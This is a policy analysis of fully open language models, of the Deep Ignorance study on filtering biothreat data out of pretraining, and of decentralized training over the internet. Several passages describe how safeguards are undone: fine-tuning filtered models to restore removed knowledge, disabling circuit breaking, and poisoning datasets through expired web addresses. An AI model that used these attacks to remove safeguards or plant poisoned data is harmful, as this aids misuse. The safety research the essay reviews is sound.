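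If America banned Chinese models, hospitals and software companies would obey the law and have to find something else, but criminals would go on using Kimi and Qwen because copies would still be on computers all over the world. If American firms had also stopped publishing their models by then, a new model from an American non-profit could be quite valuable to a hospital's security staff while giving criminals almost nothing new.

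## Fully open language models since Llama

By the end of 2026, a scammer has little reason to choose a non-profit's language model, because large firms have published stronger ones at nearly every size, usually months earlier. The replacement argument is therefore strongest for the models that non-profits and universities have released since LLaMA leaked in 2023. These groups also publish data, code and checkpoints, which are useful to scientists but could help people who want to do harm or build a more powerful model.

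### The models and who paid for them

The table lists the main fully open language models released since Llama. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The two Marin models use only some of their parameters (the "active" ones) for each token, so they take much less compute to train and run than you would expect from their total size.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Who provided the computing |
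|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, from EleutherAI | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | Stability AI |
| SmolLM3, from Hugging Face | July 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | Hugging Face |
| Apertus, from Swiss universities | September 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | The Swiss state |
| Olmo 3, from Ai2 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Ai2 |
| Marin Snowball | October 2026 | 67 billion (2 billion active) | 10 trillion | Open Athena, on Google's chips |
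| Olmicro, from Ai2 | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | Ai2 |
| Marin 535B | Main training ended in November 2026 | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18 trillion | A foundation gift |

EleutherAI trained every size of Pythia on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each model, so researchers can compare models that differ only in size or in how long they trained. Pythia is now very dated. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that Pythia's largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that GPT-NeoX-20B also did badly on. Olmicro repeats Pythia's design with newer methods and comes with 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining its smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight processors.

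Ai2's main series began in February 2024 with OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, reported that the model and code had a permissive licence and that the training data had a separate one. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2*, it was the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, on a set of academic tests. Olmo 3 added versions that reason in writing before they answer. In October 2026, Ai2 was training the next Olmo.

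Much of the money for fully open models comes from governments and chip sellers. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for open models. Marin started at Stanford in 2024 with free Google chips and one full-time employee. It now has ten and belongs to a non-profit called Open Athena (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife provided the processors for Marin's largest model (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). These donors have the same commercial interest in open models as the firms that publish their own.

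The strongest fully open model with an independent score may come from a group that is hard to call small. In September 2026, MBZUAI, a government-backed university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, along with their data and code (MBZUAI, 2026).

### How far behind they are

Most developers of fully open models compare their models with large firms' models of similar size. All the results below come from the fully open models' own developers.

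| Fully open model | Large firm's model | Time between releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 months | Marin equal or better on 16 of 19 tests |
| Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 14 months | About level on general knowledge and reasoning |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B | 7 months | Olmo slightly ahead in competition maths (72.5 to 70.9), well behind on graduate-level science questions (58.1 to 67.3) |
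| Marin Snowball | gpt-oss-20b | 15 months | About level |

The most careful comparison is in Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026), which ranked Snowball against its peers on a public list of tests that Marin had fixed as its policy. Snowball's average rank was 8.13 and gpt-oss-20b's was 8.93 (lower is better), but the difference would have to exceed 4.14 to be statistically significant. Feuer concludes that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

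Comparing only models of similar size makes small trainers look more competitive than they are, because someone with better hardware can use a bigger model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 beat every other open-weight model of any size in independent tests of general ability, coding and tasks that require a series of actions. In early September Mozilla put the best open-weight model only three points behind the best closed one on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models.

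Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the largest K2 Horizon model 31 points on the company's index, well above the median of 18 for comparable models. The company revises the index often, so this score can't be compared directly with those that Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 (a model Z.AI published in August) got on a different version. K2 Horizon is very likely well behind both, but measuring the gap precisely would require scores from the same version.

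Computing power is another rough measure. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned training of Marin 535B at 2.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By the standard rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3, which it published in December 2024. The biggest training run by a fully open American project in 2026 was therefore slightly smaller than one a Chinese company had finished two years earlier. Training methods have improved since then, so the Marin model may still turn out better than V3.

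These groups don't seem to be behind for lack of skill. Ai2's *Olmo 3* stresses that its 32-billion-parameter model came close to Qwen3 after training on about a sixth as many tokens. They also aren't really trying to win customers. Marin, for example, is building a model meant to approach the frontier rather than to be people's first choice. Dial (2026) writes in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that such a model loses value gradually as its quality falls, while a model meant to be people's first choice is worth little unless it is among the best available.

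### If a model is useless to criminals, is it useless to everyone?

If a scammer gains nothing from Olmo because Qwen is better, a hospital that wants a chatbot gains nothing from it either. Anyone who argues that better models make Olmo's release harmless has to accept this, and for everyday use it is true. Developers who want a model they can download increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. In Mozilla's August 2026 count from a popular service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

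The benefit has to come from research that needs more than the finished weights. In the paper that introduced the Pythia models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing the text used late in training would reduce gender stereotypes. They went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models relied less on stereotypes in standard tests, and their general language ability barely changed. Without the checkpoints and the exact training text, they would have had to train each model from the beginning.

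Another study, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), needed only the checkpoints. Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo from different stages of training to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens ended up more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, so more training had made the model harder to adapt. Alibaba or Meta could have discovered this with their private checkpoints, but outsiders with only a finished Qwen or Llama could not.

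Research on Qwen itself provides a third example. A common way to improve a model's reasoning is to reward it for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen2.5 maths model at random, and its score on a well-known maths test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama or OLMo. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each question in that test. It completed the rest word for word more than half the time, which strongly suggests that the questions were in its training data.

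Many papers had used Qwen to show that new training methods worked, but only Alibaba could check its training data directly, so nobody outside the company could rule out that the model was partly recalling answers from that data. Anyone can search Olmo's training data for a test question. A weaker model can therefore be more useful for research than a stronger one if its training data is open.

Ai2 lists other outside work that used its published material, including studies of gaps in models' medical knowledge and of how their reasoning develops. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, likewise sees Olmo 3's value in its transparency and accepts that it lags behind the best models.

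Still, researchers often do without any of this. Lambert's list of key open models for research has seven fully open releases and about as many that provide only weights, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. Testing a new way to remove safeguards, or to detect lies from a model's internal activity, usually requires only good weights. Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* reports that even Ai2 built DR Tulu 2, a model that researches questions on the web, by further training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

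The fully open models are also partial substitutes for one another. A student who needs a modern model with searchable training data can choose Olmo 3, Apertus, SmolLM3, Snowball or K2 Horizon, and would probably manage if one of them had never existed. On Ai2's own tests, Olmicro's largest model and SmolLM3 score almost the same, at 56.5 and 56.7. Olmicro's contribution is its smaller models, trained with the same recipe. As in 2022, this overlap reduces the benefit of each release but not the benefit of having several.

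When stronger models are available, a small group's fully open model adds little for anyone who just wants a working chatbot, but it still has research value for some scientists. Even a small research value is enough to justify the release if the added harm is close to zero. It would be a weak defence of a model that was dangerous in its own right.

### Whether data and recipes add a risk of their own

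A criminal gains almost nothing from published training data. The cheap way to make a language model better at a harmful task is to fine-tune the strongest available weights on a small amount of specialised text. Training from scratch on Ai2's 6 trillion tokens costs millions of dollars and produces a weaker model than one that can be downloaded for free.

Published data could instead matter by helping other people build capable models. *Public Intelligence* describes data as the hardest to get of the three things a good language model needs (people, computing power and data). Text for the first stage of training is no longer very scarce, but Feuer says there is very little high-quality public data for the later stage of reinforcement learning, and that start-ups buy it privately. Ai2 published the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, so it released something companies pay for. But there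 are good substitutes here too, because a start-up can generate its own worked examples with DeepSeek R1, whose licence allows this.

Most of the groups known to reuse the data are other small trainers. The Apertus team relied heavily on web text that Hugging Face had collected and cleaned, and Marin's first models used some of Ai2's data. By Cottier's estimates for EleutherAI, material like this saves a small group weeks or months. It has made fully open models better and more numerous, but it has not yet put one ahead of the large firms' open models.

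Large developers have less use for a small trainer's recipe. In the clearest recorded case of one using such a recipe, Google recently recreated the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with its own software and chips, according to Ai2. Google had been training far stronger models for years and evidently wanted to show customers that its chips could handle the training. Olmo was convenient because everything needed to repeat the run was public.

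Small groups also often adopt methods from large firms. Marin 535B uses a version of attention (the part of a language model that uses information from earlier text) that Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025. Dial explains that the Marin team chose a design similar to those in the literature so that it could rely on what others had learned about them. A recipe put together from published methods can save a competent company some engineering, but it reveals little that wasn't already public.

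There is at least one serious exception. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, published Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. He and others had tested it in a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible. In February 2025 Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as the usual method to reach the same result. Moonshot then used a modified version to train its trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2.

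Muon is good evidence that a small group's training method can spread capability in a way that its weights can't. The models from the contest were useless to Moonshot, but the method may have halved the cost of some of Moonshot's training. Anyone who worries mainly about the pace of AI development should therefore pay more attention to the methods small groups publish than to their models. Withholding models would not have stopped Muon from spreading, since a blog post and a page of code were enough. Stopping it would take limits on publishing research in general, a much bigger step that would affect every university.

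Efficiency gains in the fully open projects raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Ai2 found that its Olmo Hybrid matched the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. If that result held at the largest sizes and no firm already knew it, publishing it would help a leading developer more than any Olmo model would. Alibaba had already used a similar mix of layers in its own open models, so it probably knew about the gain.

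Public data also creates an opening for sabotage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked at image datasets that, like LAION's, consist of links, some of them to expired web addresses. For about $60, the researchers could have bought enough of these addresses to control 0.01% of the images in one such dataset, and anyone who downloaded it afterwards would have trained on whatever they put there. The big text datasets are less exposed because Ai2 and Hugging Face distribute the text itself, so later changes to a website don't affect it. Someone could still plant text on websites before the next collection, but that works against closed models too.

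Openness also helps with some problems in the data. People can find their own private information in a public dataset and ask for its removal, which they can't do with Qwen's unreleased data. Other developers can remove dangerous material from the dataset before training, as the makers of the Deep Ignorance models did.

### Reasons someone might still pick a weaker model

WormGPT's seller apparently chose GPT-J when stronger models were available, so people may not always use the strongest one. They could still choose a small group's model for its size, its licence, the languages it supports or its lack of safeguards.

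Small groups no longer have much of an advantage in offering small models, because large firms release them too. Meta's Muse Glimmer runs on a laptop, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 comes in a 4-billion-parameter version. Google's Gemma 3 270M, released in August 2025, is almost exactly the same size as the smallest Olmicro.

Permissive licences are also easy to find. According to Lambert, Qwen, gpt-oss, DeepSeek's models and Gemma 4 all have them. The strongest models have more restrictive licences. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that earn more than a certain amount by serving the model to others. That might lead a large hosting company to choose another model, but it would not stop a fraudster from using these.

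A bank or government office could choose Apertus out of legal caution, because its developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training. This is a benefit with no matching harm, since few criminals would choose a model to avoid copyright problems.

Covering more languages can make a model both more useful and more harmful. The Apertus developers trained their model on text in more than 1,000 languages, while Alibaba advertises 119 for Qwen3. One of the Apertus languages is Romansh, which about 60,000 people in Switzerland speak. If Apertus writes much better Romansh than any large firm's model, it is more useful to Romansh schools and also to anyone who wants to send scam messages in Romansh. The added harm is likely to be tiny, because there are so few possible victims and most of them are also fluent in German.

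People who want a model without safeguards can already choose from thousands of modified ones. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. A fully open release includes versions of the model from before safety training, but this saves an attacker only a modest amount of fine-tuning.

One of Ai2's latest releases is less clearly redundant. On 2 December 2026 it published MolmoWeb 2, a model that operates a web browser for a user, with its weights, data and code. Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開* (2026) reports that the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, completed 75.3% of the tasks in a test on real websites. Microsoft reports that Fara-7B, its open-weight model for the same purpose from November 2025, completed 34% on that test. The comparison is rough, since Fara is much smaller and live websites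 change. Large firms' newer open models can also control a browser, and one of them may do it as well as MolmoWeb 2. But anyone defending MolmoWeb 2 on that basis would need to name the model and show its score on the same tasks.

An automated browser could help someone run fake accounts or post misleading articles on many sites, which takes more than generating fluent text. Ai2 trained MolmoWeb 2 to refuse harmful requests, such as pretending to be a human participant in a chat room, and the 27-billion-parameter version's refusal rate in a standard test rose from 61.9% to 95.5%. Ai2 used the test's requests as a guide when writing the training examples, so the rate for unfamiliar requests may well be lower. The safeguard will stop some casual misuse, but not by anyone able to fine-tune the model, and Ai2 has also published the code and data needed to train a version without it.

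## Deep Ignorance: models trained without biothreat data

In August 2025 EleutherAI released a set of language models meant to help other developers make their open models safer. It built them with the UK's AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford, and before training, the team removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that never learns such material is harder to misuse than one that learns it and then gets safety training. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, had criticised the release of Stable Diffusion three years earlier.

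The models are too weak to be very useful as chatbots, so their release could reduce risk only if developers of stronger models also trained without biothreat data.

### Finding the text to remove

For examples of what to remove, the team used 24,453 research papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The papers come from the makers of WMDP, a public test of potentially dangerous knowledge. Both the papers and the test cover "proxy" knowledge, which is related to the dangerous kind but harmless enough to publish.

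The filter had two stages. In the first, a Meta language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple program then flagged every document containing at least two of them, which came to about 8% of the web pages in the main training data. The method was crude, and the list included words as ordinary as "bioinformatics". On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless.

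In the second stage, a small classifier screened the flagged documents and restored those that appeared harmless. For some models, the team skipped this stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged.

The full two-stage filtering process used only 0.83% as much computation as training one model. It took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, while training a model took about five days on 128 H100s. The computing contract for all the training runs cost $476,000, and CoreWeave, EleutherAI's old supplier, donated processors for developing the filters.

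Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, uses the same design as Pythia, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team also trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, so that any difference in the models' knowledge would come from the filter. It made further versions with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects. The team published 18 versions in total, with code and training data, but withheld the text it had filtered out.

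### What the models still knew

WMDP's biology questions are multiple-choice, and many are badly written. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the answer options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model doesn't see the four options together, so it can't compare them.

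The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is the academic exam that EleutherAI's earlier models did badly on, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Training data | Biothreat proxy, options shown | Biothreat proxy, options hidden | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
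| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 55.4 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because some questions still give clues to the answer. General ability barely changed, even though the blocklist had removed a lot of harmless biology text. EleutherAI's team wrote in the blog version of *Deep Ignorance* that this surprised them, and that removing too little now seemed a more common problem than removing too much.

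These are tests of factual recall in models that weren't trained to hold a conversation. They don't measure whether a model could help someone do laboratory work, which takes more than knowing facts.

### How long the ignorance lasted

Earlier safeguards for open models usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subjects. Further training on harmless text did not change their scores on the biothreat questions, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking.

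O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and somebody who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think finding good training material would be harder, since the WMDP papers and tests cost over $200,000 to produce and are fairly harmless. That is plausible for a lone amateur, but it is less reassuring about a state programme, which has its own experts, or about a skilled group that restores the knowledge once and republishes the model for everyone.

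The more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use information somebody gives it. Deep Ignorance tested models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no version withstood further training combined with supplied text.

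Deep Ignorance points out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model. But a novice may not understand a technical paper, and a capable model can explain it and answer follow-up questions. The study's 2025 models were too weak to do this well. Many open models released since can search the web on their own and reason about what they find, so this limitation of filtering training data matters more now than when the study came out.

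Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. It can remove specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents, but removing toxic text in earlier experiments did not reliably make models resist misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, add that nobody yet knows how well filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

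### Did it take a small group to show this?

Large developers were already filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues cite public mentions of it by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, told Fortune (2025) that little such research is public because most universities and non-profits can't afford it and companies are "incredibly secretive".

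OpenAI's gpt-oss is the clearest case of a firm filtering its training data without being prompted by *Deep Ignorance*. According to the model's documentation, OpenAI removed hazardous biological material by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. *Deep Ignorance* cites OpenAI's safety paper on gpt-oss, so it can't have influenced OpenAI's filtering.

However, Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers found the company's filter ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but they can't check this because developers don't report those details. A less encouraging possibility is that the larger gpt-oss model can work out some of what the filter removed, since it has about 17 times as many parameters as the Deep Ignorance models and is much better at reasoning.

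Anthropic published a similar experiment on 19 August 2025, within days of EleutherAI's. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and their model's score on questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the first two filters in the table above removed 42% and 50% with the options shown, though the models and questions differed. Chen and colleagues call EleutherAI's study concurrent, and they can't have started theirs in response to it, because training pairs of models from scratch takes too long.

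Without EleutherAI's work, the public would still have learned that month that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere, but not how well the effect survives further training, which is the main question for open weights. Chen and colleagues left that question to future work and cited O'Brien and colleagues on it. Anthropic also had less reason to study it, because it doesn't publish its models' weights.

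A government institute with half a million dollars could have hired a group other than EleutherAI for the study, although few groups outside the large companies had trained so many models from scratch and were free to publish everything. I guess that without EleutherAI, a comparable public test would have come six months to two years later.

### What other developers did with it

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026) cites the Deep Ignorance result as evidence that filtering works and tests a finer method, which removes individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering had less effect on smaller models.

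A filtered model lacks the same knowledge for every user, so a vaccine laboratory that needs virology has to use a separate model. In July 2026, Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, proposed a way round this. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small removable module to every layer of a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, but the rest of the model does so only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the modules, which the developer can keep for a trusted laboratory and delete for everyone else.

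With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules to keep or delete. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. It worked better when half the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. With those labels missing, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, while the modular model predicted it as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through.

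Roland and colleagues tested resistance to further training with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect that with more training, even filtered models would regain some of the removed knowledge. They also found that as models grow, removal becomes more effective relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In a blog post about the work, however, they acknowledge that bigger models still do better on the removed subjects in absolute terms. Absolute performance matters for safety because a person planning an attack would rely on what the model actually knows.

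*Deep Ignorance* had some influence on this project. Roland and colleagues cite it for the claim that filtered models resist tampering, treat filtering as the standard to match, and thank O'Brien for comments on a draft. But they took the basic technique, gradient routing, from a 2024 paper whose first author also co-wrote theirs, and Anthropic had its own filtering experiments, so the project would probably have gone ahead anyway. The project's method has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic wrote in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it was "not sure it ever will be".

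The work has come up in the debate over Chinese open models. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei named modular training as a possible way to make open weights safer (AE Studio, 2026).

Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, gives EleutherAI the most direct credit. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Two weeks later the company explained its approach to safety in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which cites *Deep Ignorance* and lists Anthropic, EleutherAI and the UK institute as the groups whose data filtering Thinking Machines was building on.

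But the company described filtering as an open research question. After four outside organisations and its own staff had tested Inkling, the company justified the release by arguing that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This replacement argument is the usual defence of small groups' releases, though the company had far more money than EleutherAI, whose safety research it cited.

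Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. Developers who filter web pages but also train on text from an unfiltered model could reintroduce some of the knowledge they removed, unless they filter that text too.

The study therefore influenced research, and at least one large developer of open models noticed it. There is no public evidence that it changed the training data of any model a large firm has released, but firms disclose so little about their data that this could have happened without outsiders knowing.

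### Filtered models in a world with unfiltered ones

The Deep Ignorance models themselves protect almost nobody, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can download a stronger model whose developer did not filter out biothreat data. The availability of stronger models is also why a redundant release harms almost nobody.

Defenders of the work reply that the method is meant for future models. This is a good reply, because developers can filter data only before training on it. Filtering would be worthwhile for the first open model that could otherwise give a novice much real help with a biological weapon, even though weaker unfiltered models are widely available. It would achieve much less if an existing open model already gives that help.

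The benefit also depends on how many developers filter. Suppose one firm filters the first open model that could give such help, and an unfiltered equivalent takes three months on average to appear. By Commey's formula, almost every attacker would then have a substitute within a year. One firm's filtering would gain some time, which may be valuable if governments or vaccine makers use it. Longer protection would require nearly every leading open developer, American and Chinese, to filter. This is easier to ask for because filtering takes little computing power, but a firm whose customers include drug companies may not want a model ignorant of virology.

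A filter could also encourage riskier releases. Thinking Machines hopes that each new defence will allow developers to open models that were previously too dangerous to publish. That is a benefit if the defence works. But if the model can infer the information the filter removed or find it through a web search, the developer will have published a model it would otherwise have kept private.

To help settle this, somebody could run the same 300-million-token test on two much larger models, one filtered and one not, and also let them search the web. Training them would cost far more than $476,000, so a large firm or a government would have to pay.

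## Model training over the internet by small groups

Since 2024, a few start-ups have trained language models on computers around the world, linked only by the internet. Large firms had already released models that were as good or better, so the replacement argument applies easily to the start-ups' model weights. It is harder to apply to their training methods, which could help people without a large data centre build powerful models. These methods could also weaken rules that depend on large data centres being few and easy to find.

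### Why training usually happens in one place

Developers usually train a large model by giving each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group computes how every weight should change to predict its batch better. The groups then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the average before any group starts the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

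Machines in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times slower. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model like DeepSeek V3 in the ordinary way at that speed would take about 5,000 years.

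The other problem is unreliable machines, because in ordinary training one machine's failure can stop all the others. Even in its own data centre, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3.1 model.

### DiLoCo

In November 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *DiLoCo* (distributed low-communication training), a way for sites training a model together to exchange far less data. Each site gets a copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then average their changes, update the shared model and start again from it.

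A single weight might start at 0.50. After 100 steps on its own text, site A has moved it to 0.62, a change of 0.12. Site B has moved it to 0.54, a change of 0.04. The average change is 0.08, so both sites restart from 0.58. (DiLoCo also adds momentum, which pushes the weight a little further in the direction it moved in earlier rounds.) The sites do this for every weight in the model.

The table shows the saving for a model with 10 billion parameters, assuming links of one gigabit a second and 23 seconds of computing per step. With the usual averaging method, each site sends data equal to about twice the model's size per exchange.

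| When sites exchange changes | Data each site sends | Time to send it | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 80 GB | 10.7 minutes | 3% |
| After every 100 steps | 80 GB | 10.7 minutes | 78% |
| After every 100 steps, with each number rounded to one byte | 20 GB | 2.7 minutes | 93% |

In DeepMind's main test, eight workers each trained a copy of a 150-million-parameter model for 500 steps between exchanges. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

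The method works less well with more sites, because their copies of the model diverge. Epoch AI, citing the follow-up study *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), says going from one site to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the computing by a third. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much computing as one data centre to produce an equally good model.

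### Which runs were really distributed

Only four of the seven models below were trained from scratch over the internet.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Starting point | Where the training ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect | November 2024 | 10 billion | Scratch | Up to 14 machines on three continents |
| INTELLECT-2, from Prime Intellect | May 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | More than 800 machines |
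| Consilience, from Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | Scratch | Approved participants' machines |
| INTELLECT-3, from Prime Intellect | November 2025 | 106 billion | Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air | One cluster |
| Hermes 4.3, from Nous Research | Around the end of 2025 | 36 billion | ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B | 24 machines in several data centres |
| Covenant-72B, from Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | Scratch | About 17 sites at a time |
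| Pluralis-8B, from Pluralis Research | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | Scratch | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and one-byte numbers, a setup much like the one in the last row of the earlier table. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 contributors supplied the machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Training on a trillion tokens took 42 days. The machines spent 83% of their time training when spread across three continents, and 96% when all were in the United States.

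INTELLECT-1 performed poorly for its size. It scored 37.5% on the MMLU exam, while Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was over a year old and had been trained on twice as much text, scored 54.8%. Further training, partly on the outputs of Meta's largest Llama, raised INTELLECT-1's score to 49.9%. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was released around the same time, used a similar amount of computing and is less than a sixth of the size.

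For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect switched to reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections better. Contributors' machines mostly write trial answers, and a smaller group of machines uses the scored answers to update the model. Contributors can work with a copy that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest one. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025), but most of the model's ability came from the Alibaba model it was built on.

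Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 more conventionally, on 512 processors in a single cluster over two months, starting from a Chinese company's model. The company opened its training system to customers as a paid service in May 2026, according to Sacra's profile *prime intellect*.

Nous Research took a different approach to slow connections. Its *Democratizing AI* explains that the machines exchange changes after every step but compress them first, much as JPEG compresses a photograph, so that they send only the largest components. Nous planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, but the version tested in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) had been trained on 1.2 trillion. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous described its next step as moving "from provability to performance".

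Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 twice from a ByteDance model, once over the internet using its own network and once conventionally. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the network-trained version did better on a set of tests. Nous also promotes the model for refusing very few requests. Internet training isn't to blame for any risk this creates, because the conventionally trained version shows that Nous could have made a similar model without it.

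Covenant-72B is the strongest of the models trained from scratch. Each site trained for 20 minutes, then sent only one in 64 of its changes to the model, rounded to two bits, and saved the rest for later rounds. Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the sites spent about 94.5% of their time training. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B on the same version of the test. Llama 2 was 32 months old by then, though it had trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

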